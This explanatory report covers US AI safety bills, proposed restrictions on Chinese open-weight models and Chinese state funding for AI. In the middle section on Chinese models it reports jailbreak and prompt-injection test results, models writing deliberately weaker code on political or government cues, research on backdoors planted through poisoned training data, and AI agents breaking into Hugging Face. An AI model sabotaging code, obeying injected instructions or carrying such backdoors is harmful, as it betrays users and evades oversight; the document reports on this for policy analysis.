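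Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the threshold in Anthropic's draft is very high and leaves out harms such as fraud. But the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds similarly high thresholds in all the current US bills. Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act more in who decides. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would have a judge decide first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a court hearing before any order protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but a developer could finish uploading a model's weights before the hearing.

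Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or budgets more than $1 billion a year for AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Those criteria don't distinguish between open and closed models. Amodei's position therefore amounts to equal testing for the largest developers and a power to block deployments. If that power extends to reversing deployments, it can fully work only on closed models.

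### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, goes much further. Sanders's office announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. According to the bill's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

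The summary doesn't mention open weights, but its definition would affect them more than closed models because it includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The developer of a closed model controls who can modify it, while an open developer would have to prove that no outsider could easily modify the published model to reach that level, which is much harder. The forbidden level is also vague, so a strict regulator could argue that the best current models already match people across "a broad range" of tasks.

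The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could not do that once thousands of people had the weights, so the bill would depend on preventing their release.

### Does a testing duty amount to a ban?

Defenders of open models sometimes say that mandatory testing amounts to a ban. Whether it does depends on what a developer must do to comply, and when.

An open developer can meet nearly any requirement that applies before release. It can give examiners the weights, which it plans to publish anyway, and let them retrain the model to see what an attacker could get out of it. It can also publish a report, wait 30 or 60 days, and change the training if the examiners find something bad. Training data is more sensitive to hand over, but equally so for a closed developer. S. 2938 requires nothing beyond these steps, so in practice it isn't a ban on publishing weights.

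Conditions that apply after release are harder to meet, because a developer can't monitor, cut off or update copies on other people's machines. It can also report only the incidents it hears of. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by starting its 72-hour reporting deadline when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

A shutdown requirement is the hardest condition for a developer that publishes weights to meet. Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Lieu's office. OpenAI can switch off a model that exists only on servers it controls, but a company that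 had published its weights could switch off only its own service.

An open developer can obey a law that orders it to stop distributing a model. But if a law requires the developer to be able to disable every copy, no open developer can comply, so the law bans all open models above its threshold without mentioning them. The FRONTIER Act imposes the first kind of requirement, because its orders restrict what the developer and its associates do. The Institute for Security and Technology describes Anthropic's framework as letting the government "reverse" deployments, which could mean either requirement, so a bill based on the framework should specify which.

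The American AI Security Act could stop a developer from publishing weights, depending on what the NSA recommends. Suppose the NSA finds that two models, one closed and one open, are equally good at breaking into hospital networks, and recommends that both developers check customers' identities and filter dangerous requests. The closed developer might do this in a few weeks. The open developer could do it on its own servers, but anyone who downloaded the weights could ignore the recommendation. The open developer would have to remove the ability from the model itself, which worked only modestly when Moonshot tried it with K3.1 Pro, or keep the weights private, so the review would in effect ban publishing them. The NSA could avoid this by setting a goal, such as keeping the model below a certain level of hacking ability, and letting each developer choose how to reach it. Some open models would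 still fail because of their capabilities.

### Should open and closed models face the same tests?

The main argument for testing open and closed models equally is that an open release is permanent, so a test beforehand is the last point at which the developer or the government can be sure of having any effect. Exempting open models, as the Trump administration has done in its voluntary reviews, removes the check where a mistake is hardest to correct. An exemption could also encourage developers to publish a model's weights to avoid a test they expected it to fail.

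Defenders of open models reply that applying the same test to open and closed models puts open ones at a disadvantage. A closed model can pass with the help of filters and identity checks that an open model can't rely on, so more open models will fail at the same level of ability. This is true, but open models also carry more risk, since an attacker who downloads the weights doesn't face the filters either. The defenders' case is stronger on benefits. A reviewer who looks only for dangers will ignore benefits such as a hospital's ability to keep patients' data on its own machines. Of the bills discussed here, only the FRONTIER Act explicitly directs evaluators to weigh benefits against risks, and only for the richest developers.

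Cost is a weaker objection than it may seem, because hobbyists and universities don't train models that take 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a model of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, or some $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Hobbyists and universities do adapt such models, however, so a bill needs a clear exemption for small modifications, which S. 2938 lacks.

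Opponents also suspect that closed companies want these rules to hold back cheaper rivals. Axios expected Amodei's essay to bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own dominance, and Mother Jones notes that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic can answer that its proposal would apply to its own models and that the government has already taken two of them offline once. But Anthropic has no open Claude models, so it would lose nothing from a condition that only closed models could meet, even if the rule applied to every company. There is good reason to read the conditions closely, though Anthropic's interest in them is little evidence about whether testing is a good idea.

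The most serious objection is that if American open models wait two months for a review and Chinese ones don't, developers around the world may build on the Chinese ones, and the public will have access to similar abilities anyway. Supporters of testing can answer that few open models are near 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 probably used a fifth of that at most, so an American company could match it without reaching the threshold in S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act. But that threshold is also a weakness in the bills, because they would not have required anyone to test K3, which AISI and CAISI found could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

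Finally, the proposals depend on someone being able to test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that most of what would make OpenAI's plan work "has yet to be built", including the definitions of thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing. The same is largely true of the bills. Until those definitions and institutions exist, officials may delay models out of caution or approve them without knowing what they can do, and a wrong approval of an open model can't be reversed. A fixed deadline, a published standard and a right of appeal would reduce the risk of excessive delay and help the law survive a free-speech challenge, but only better tests would reduce the risk of wrong approvals.

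The case for testing the largest open models before release seems stronger than the case for exempting them, provided that the law bases its rules on what a model can do and doesn't require developers to control copies after publication.

### What could pass

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by the start of December 2026. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. These majorities help Trahan, who may proceed with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte.

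Democrats still can't pass any of these bills, including a mandatory review, without Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Trump expressly avoided mandatory licensing in his June order, and CNA reports that he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Obernolte, a Republican, had not yet agreed to Trahan's changes.

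## Which US proposals are aimed at Chinese open models?

Some US proposals are aimed specifically at models from China, while the bills on testing would apply to very large models from any country. The China-specific proposals range from a ban on importing any Chinese AI technology to rules about what federal agencies may buy. By early December 2026, only a few narrow ones had taken effect.

### Hawley's import ban

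In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (Hawley, 2025) proposed banning imports of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The ban would have started 180 days after the bill became law. Anyone who wilfully broke it would have faced the export-control statute's criminal penalties, which go up to 20 years in prison.

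The definitions are broad. They cover anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and they count every copyrighted work as intellectual property. The ban would clearly have covered DeepSeek's weights, and it might also have covered a paper from a Beijing university describing a better way to train models. Other sections would have forbidden Americans to do AI research with Chinese universities or companies, with fines of up to $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for a person.

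The bill would have done little about Chinese models already in the country. It doesn't forbid anyone to own or run one, so a company that had R1 on its servers before the deadline could apparently have gone on using it. The bill also doesn't define importing, so it is unclear whether downloading a copy from an American server would have counted. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to settle such questions in regulations.

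The bill's ban on exports might have hurt American open developers more. It covers AI technology sent to China and, unlike current export regulations, has no exception for published information. A prosecutor could therefore have treated Meta's next open release as an export.

Congress did not pass the bill, which will lapse in January 2027 with the others. The idea of a general ban came back in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

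### The dispute over Kimi K3

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, was already a US complaint by then. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell access in China, so a Chinese developer that wants to train on their models' answers has to get those answers indirectly, for instance through accounts under false names. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*.

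The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed a bill on improper distillation. According to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), the draft would have the government identify the Chinese and Russian organisations responsible, then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or sanctioning them under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

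Chinese open models were also winning customers. Two days after K3 launched, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use, and K3 was not yet among them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. But because of the June export directive, Fable 5 was public for only about eighteen days before K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but it must have done most of the work on a model of K3's size before then. Moonshot could also have distilled older Claude models, though that would be a different accusation.

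Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remarked that "open source is not open season on American IP". In an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras writes that policymakers had begun to consider measures that could in effect ban access to Chinese open models. American companies objected quickly:

- On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors would keep access to the models. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models in their products.
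- On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies wrote that open weights strengthen competition and may be one of the most important routes to safety.

The signatories have commercial interests in open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft rents out servers to run them. The survey covered open models from every country, so it doesn't show how many of the founders depended on Chinese ones. But it does suggest that a ban would affect many small companies, which had nothing to do with any distillation.

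Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that some of the argument in Silicon Valley was about hardware, because Alibaba's cloud unit and a computing platform built on Huawei chips had already adapted K3 to run without Nvidia's products. Also on 27 July, more than 30 companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to defend access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*).

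### What became law and what remained talk

The table separates the measures in force from those that officials only proposed or discussed.

| Measure | Effect on Chinese open models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu on the Entity List | Exports to the company need a licence | In force since January 2025 |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems | In force; public since October 2026 |
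| Hawley's bill | Import ban | Introduced January 2025, not enacted |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies need special approval to buy or use them | Introduced June 2025 |
| Huizenga's bill | Possible sanctions or blacklisting for improper distillation | Draft reported in April 2026 |
| General ban on access | Would stop private use too | Discussed in July 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Ban on government devices and in software that agencies buy | In House committee since October 2026 |
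| House committees' recommendations | Bans in government systems and sensitive infrastructure | Published November 2026, not enacted |

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025) reports that the government listed Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, over alleged ties to the Chinese military, which Zhipu denies. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to get American chips and software. But Americans may still download its models, and Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If Commerce listed Moonshot, its K3 model would remain just as available.

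Sanctions under the 1977 law could go further, because the president can use them to forbid Americans from dealing with a foreign company. They would probably affect K3 more than GLM-5.2, because cloud companies could no longer sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, while a host can download GLM-5.2 without contacting Zhipu. A court would then have to decide whether downloading a free file counts as dealing with the company, and whether the law's protection for informational materials covers weights.

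### Keeping Chinese models out of government

Procurement bans are the easiest of these measures to defend, because a government can decline to buy a product without forbidding anyone else to use it. Even Schnapper-Casteras, who opposes a general ban, accepts that federal agencies have ample freedom to choose American models.

The No Adversarial AI Act would bar agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved, MeriTalk reported. Its sponsors were John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat.

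The China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* describes a wider ban on agencies using any Chinese-developed model, open or closed. Josh Gottheimer, who is also behind the American AI Security Act, announced the bill on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 1 October with Nick LaLota, a New York Republican.

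Much depends on what it means for software to rely on a model. Suppose an agency wants to buy Cursor, a programming tool made by the American company Anysphere. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further. An official would probably conclude that Cursor relies on a Chinese model because Composer 2 would not exist without K2.5, even though the two have different weights and names and using Composer 2 need not send any data to Moonshot.

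Other cases are harder to classify. A start-up might train its own model from scratch, partly on answers that Alibaba's Qwen wrote. That model would be a derivative in the broad sense, although it would contain none of Qwen's weights. Another company might sell a program that lets customers choose among twenty models, one of them Qwen. A broad definition would bar both products, and a seller might not know that a supplier had used a Chinese model. A narrow definition, limited to weights copied and retrained, would be easier to apply but also easier to avoid.

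Lawmakers often attach such restrictions to the annual defence bill because Congress passes one nearly every year. On 1 December Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were still pressing to add chip provisions to the 2027 bill. One of these, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely. The House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions. Such restrictions would affect the quality of the next Chinese models without limiting who in America may use them.

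### The House committees' study

In November, Moolenaar's committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint study of why American companies use Chinese models. Over seven months, they requested documents and briefings from three companies, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics.

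The chairmen were harsher on the companies when they opened the inquiry in April, declaring that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by July they had acknowledged, in a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, that Chinese open models can offer lower costs and greater customisation.

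Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in its customer support, and told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. It treats their outputs as untrusted, checks the files for tampering, and runs overlapping safeguards, according to Uren (2026), who reviewed the study for the security publication Lawfare. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, a large federal contractor with its own AI models, bought Anysphere in August, so Anysphere now has other reasons to switch.

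The study uses data from OpenRouter to estimate how common the practice is, since three companies that the committees picked for investigation can't show that. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so the Chinese share was above 30%. The committees warn that such figures could "drastically understate" real use because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

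They could also overstate it, because OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare many models, while a bank that buys only from OpenAI has no need of a marketplace. Tokens are also a poor measure of spending, since companies tend to give cheap models the bulk work. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that Chinese models went from 1% to 30% of "global AI workloads" in about a year, but these numbers closely match OpenRouter's and probably describe only that marketplace. Downloads give a more modest picture. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%.

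The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, which is possible but extreme. Fortune (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5.00 per million input tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.14, a 36-fold difference, but V4 Flash is the lighter of DeepSeek's two V4 models. The stronger V4-Pro costs about a twelfth as much as GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3, at $3, costs 60% as much. OpenRouter's analysts put the usual saving from Chinese models at 60% to 90%, which would make American models two and a half to ten times as expensive. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* gives four to six times.

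The study also doesn't estimate what it costs a company to run a model itself. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. Renting 64 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.1 million a year, excluding the staff to maintain them. That makes sense for a company as large as DoorDash, but a start-up would normally pay a hosting provider to run the model.

The committees made twelve recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that these would ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. Sellers would provide an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, to help show what software relies on. Private companies outside those areas could keep using Chinese models, though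 the committees caution them against it, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

The rule for federal contracts could also reduce the use of Chinese models in other work. An engineering firm that designs a bridge for the government might have to keep Chinese models out of that project, and many firms would find it simpler to stop using them altogether than to maintain two sets of tools.

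### Are Chinese models unsafe to use?

The best evidence comes from tests by CAISI, which found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in something they read, such as an email.

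The first result matters less for an open model than it seems, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Hijacking is a real problem for a company that lets an agent handle its customers' records. But in the same tests, OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so neither result is a general feature of open weights. The Manhattan Institute suggests that China may have made its models easy to misuse on purpose. DeepSeek could just as well have spent less on safety training, and the tests don't show which explanation is right.

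Two other experiments are more troubling because the security of the models' code depended on political details in the prompt. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if they were irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen told four Chinese coding models that the user worked for the US government, and three of them wrote more vulnerable code. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%.

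Nobody has shown that a developer intended this, and it could be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain political subjects. The intention hardly matters to a buyer, though, and a federal agency can't easily hide its identity from a model that reads its files. This is a good argument for keeping such models away from government code, but a weaker one for banning them at a food-delivery company, which can scan the code and has no reason to mention Tibet.

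Hidden sabotage is harder to rule out. Research by Anthropic and AISI showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The Manhattan Institute concedes that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any Chinese model, but argues that the burden of proof should not rest on the user. Fedasiuk points out that China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese developers to help the state. Chinese officials couldn't use that law to get data from an American company's offline server, but they might use it to influence what goes into a model's next release.

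Uren finds the study "a bit handwavy" on these risks. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems, but that is true of every model. They also did not show that a Chinese model had led to an attack or a leak at any of the three companies.

The study also warns about attackers, citing an American developer's report from September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. It concludes that a six-month lag is no longer a safe assumption. But five months is within the range AISI had already estimated, so the example mainly shows that the models now reaching the public have dangerous abilities. The study also mentions breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to press reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A US procurement ban would not have stopped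 that attacker. A broad ban could even hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

### Does distillation justify a ban?

According to the House study, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned about the practice. If the findings are right, the American companies paid for research that their competitors used to make cheaper products.

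Schnapper-Casteras, whose firm invests in AI companies, replies that whether distillation is theft depends on how the developer got the other model's outputs. The committees seem to agree, because they want American open developers to have "lawful access" to closed American models for training. They also complain that American companies sell training data to Chinese laboratories, which may be unwise but isn't theft.

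A ban would also punish users who took no part in any wrongdoing by Moonshot, such as a start-up in Ohio that downloaded K3. If Moonshot created thousands of false accounts, the government can pursue the company for fraud, prosecute any theft of trade secrets and restrict its access to chips. Supporters of a ban could answer that Moonshot is out of reach in Beijing, so the only way to make distillation unprofitable is to take away its American customers. That works fairly well against hosted access and paid licences but badly against free downloads, which earn Moonshot nothing directly.

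### Would American companies become dependent?

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models could be a bigger problem, since companies can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from.

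The comparison fits the models' hidden origins better than it fits companies' dependence on them. Nobody can switch off or reprice a model that a company has already downloaded under a permanent licence, and the chairmen themselves say that replacing one can take months of work, not years. A company that uses a closed American model is more exposed to a shutdown or a price change. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June because of an order from their own government.

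Dependence on future versions is more plausible. A company that builds on K2.5 will want its successors, and Moonshot already tightened its licence terms with K3. According to the study, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If it did so when no American open model was nearly as good, users would have to stay on an ageing model or pay much more for a closed one.

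A ban would cause the same loss immediately. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told The Wire China that if American developers are losing clients like Airbnb, it is a sign that their approach is not working well. An alternative that companies would choose for themselves would be a better remedy for dependence than a ban.

### Building American open models instead

Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab all publish models, but Uren considers them worse than the Chinese ones. The American models also often have stricter licences, which the companies could loosen without training new models. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81% of Chinese open models with more than 20 billion parameters carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones.

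In September Congress advanced a bill that would promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicity alone probably won't change much, since companies such as DoorDash already knowingly use Chinese models.

The House committees want a larger, national initiative that would give qualified developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, with federal agencies as the first big customers. The initiative could also include a prize competition and legal access to the outputs of the best closed models. Uren likes the plan but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to fight that access, because it would give their American competitors the same kind of outputs that Chinese developers allegedly obtained by fraud.

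Closed developers have asked Congress for a "safe harbor" from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. Anthropic and Google could then, for example, share lists of suspicious accounts without fear of a lawsuit. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection on the condition that any company claiming it publishes capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

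The schedule matters because a company that builds a product on an open model wants to know that another model will follow. American releases have mostly been one-off decisions. Once the weights were public, many hosts could compete to serve them, and prices would move towards the cost of computing, as they have for many Chinese models.

The Institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's other products, and that the range of models that meet all three conditions is narrow. It may be even narrower than it sounds, because an American release that beat every Chinese open model would be the strongest model anyone could download, and so probably the most useful one for attackers too. It would also be easy to distil, because anyone could run it on their own computer without an account. The exchange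 is also voluntary, so Anthropic would take part only if it valued antitrust protection more than the secrecy of its older models.

On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

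## How does the Chinese state support open models?

The House committees want the United States to fund open models. China already spends a great deal on AI through national funds, city subsidies and state-backed laboratories, but most of the money is available to open and closed developers alike. Chinese leaders praise open source in speeches and plans, but the schemes that pay for openness are small and mostly reward datasets, software communities or research tools rather than the published weights of a large model.

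### Open source in national policy

Chinese leaders promoted openness in AI before large language models existed. According to *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026), the 2017 national AI plan made openness one of its four basic principles. Hardly anyone was publishing large models then, so the principle probably referred more to shared software and data than to model weights.

The most detailed national text is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 to speed up the use of AI across the economy. In point 11, on open source, the government promises to support open-source communities and to set up ways of evaluating and rewarding contributions to them. It encourages universities to count these contributions towards students' course credits and the achievements of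 their staff. The point has no budget and does not require any company to publish anything. Elsewhere, the State Council calls AI an "international public good" and wants open technology to help poorer countries catch up.

A text like this works mainly by directing what ministries and cities put in their own programmes. The industry ministry and several other agencies followed in January 2026 with a plan for AI in manufacturing. One of its goals is a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, according to *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

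The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is much briefer on the subject. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, the chapter on applying AI has one sentence about strengthening the open-source ecosystem and improving how it operates. A list of international projects also includes "globally open-source technology systems and community ecosystems", but the plan gives far more space to computing power.

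Observers disagree about how strongly the plan supports AI. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the plan's tone "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese developers are doing. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet*, written for the German think tank MERICS shortly before the plan's adoption, sees an "all-in embrace" that may not succeed. Either way, open source is a minor item in the plan.

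Xi Jinping gave open source its most prominent endorsement in a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He had never attended the conference before. In the published text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He attached no condition to that sentence, but his next point was that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control. Officials could therefore cite the speech to justify either funding or restricting an open model.

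### Money for AI companies

In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its controls on chips, China's industry and finance ministries set up a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the fund is meant for young companies along the supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars. Less than a year later, the finance ministry and the state planning commission launched a venture fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Its three regional branches have since signed more than 25 deals, but these also cover chips, quantum technology and medicines, so only part of the money is for AI.

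Both funds belong to a much larger system. Government guidance funds, which invest state money in industries the government wants to develop, have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades. Nearly a quarter of the capital they invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a broad category. The government has given more money to chipmakers than to model developers. The latest round of its semiconductor fund, in 2024, came to $47.5 billion, almost six times the size of the AI fund.

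State money has also replaced much of the foreign investment in Chinese venture capital. Deals with a foreign investor made up 54.8% of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023. Wang writes that state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to venture funds in 2024. A private venture firm that buys a stake in a model developer may therefore be investing government money, which makes it difficult to separate state from private support.

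Cities add their own money. Huanqiu (2025) reports that Shenzhen and its districts planned to raise 4.5 billion yuan for AI support in 2025. Hangzhou, home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, published a draft plan for 2025 that set a target of more than 100 billion yuan for funds investing in AI. The city, which invited comments on the draft, also proposed to share the cost of failed experiments with companies doing basic research on large models. That could be worth a lot to a developer like DeepSeek, which tries unusual designs, but the draft doesn't show that any company was paid.

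### What a compute voucher pays for

Compute vouchers repay part of a company's computing bill. Each city sets its own terms, which vary considerably. Shenzhen is a large technology centre in the south, and Wenzhou is a smaller manufacturing city on the east coast.

| City | Who may claim | Share of the bill | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Companies, universities and research institutes that spend at least 500,000 yuan a year | Up to 50%, or 60% for companies less than a year old | 10 million yuan a year per claimant |
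| Shanghai | Organisations in the city that develop or apply large models | Up to 30% from the city, or up to 100% for at most a year if a district contributes | 600 million yuan for the whole city |
| Wenzhou | Companies, universities and research institutes | Generally up to 30% for domestic computing power and 10% for other computing power | 500,000 yuan a year per claimant |

The Shenzhen terms come from the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's 2025 voucher guide, and the same rates and cap applied in 2026. The city had raised the cap from 3 million yuan in 2024. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) puts the city's budget at about $84 million. The full text of Shanghai's measures also includes the more generous offer to new and small companies. Wenzhou's city government (2025) published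 its terms a month later.

In Shenzhen, the subsidy is:

voucher = 50% of the bill or 10 million yuan, whichever is lower

Suppose a three-year-old company in Shenzhen wants to train a model and signs a contract for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) of computing power with a provider on the city's approved list. It sends the contract to the bureau and receives a voucher for up to 4 million yuan. It pays the provider 4 million yuan in cash and the rest with the voucher. Once the work is done, the provider claims the voucher's value from the city, as the bureau's 2026 guide for providers describes. The two companies may not be affiliated, because otherwise a group could rent computing power from itself at an inflated price and have the city pay half.

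If the company were less than a year old, the voucher could cover 4.8 million yuan of the 8-million-yuan contract. If the contract were for 30 million yuan, the 10-million-yuan cap would limit the voucher to a third of the bill instead of half. For the 8-million-yuan contract, Shanghai would pay up to 2.4 million yuan without a district's help, and Wenzhou would pay 500,000.

These sums help a small company far more than a leading developer. Renting chips for Kimi K3's training run of 1 to 2 × 10^25 operations would have cost $14 million to $28 million, by the same rough method that gives $140 million for a run of 10^26 operations. Shenzhen's maximum of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, would cover 5% to 10% of that, and Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, probably couldn't claim it because it is in Beijing.

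None of this support depends on whether the company publishes the finished model. None of the seven points on the bureau's 2026 checklist for voucher applications concerns publication. They include whether the applicant is a legal entity in Shenzhen and whether other public money already covers the same project. The cities' support depends more on whose chips a company uses. Wenzhou pays a tripled rate for domestic computing power, and Shanghai pays up to 10% of the cost of building facilities that use it.

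Cities also issue model vouchers, which subsidise the customers of AI developers. The Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology repays up to 30% of what a company spends on access to models, normally capped at 1 million yuan a year. The model must be registered with the national internet regulator. The subsidy covers subscriptions and paid access through a programming interface, which closed models also offer. A company that downloads an open model for free and runs it on its own machines has no access fees to reclaim, so the vouchers may support hosted access more than downloads.

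### The national computing network

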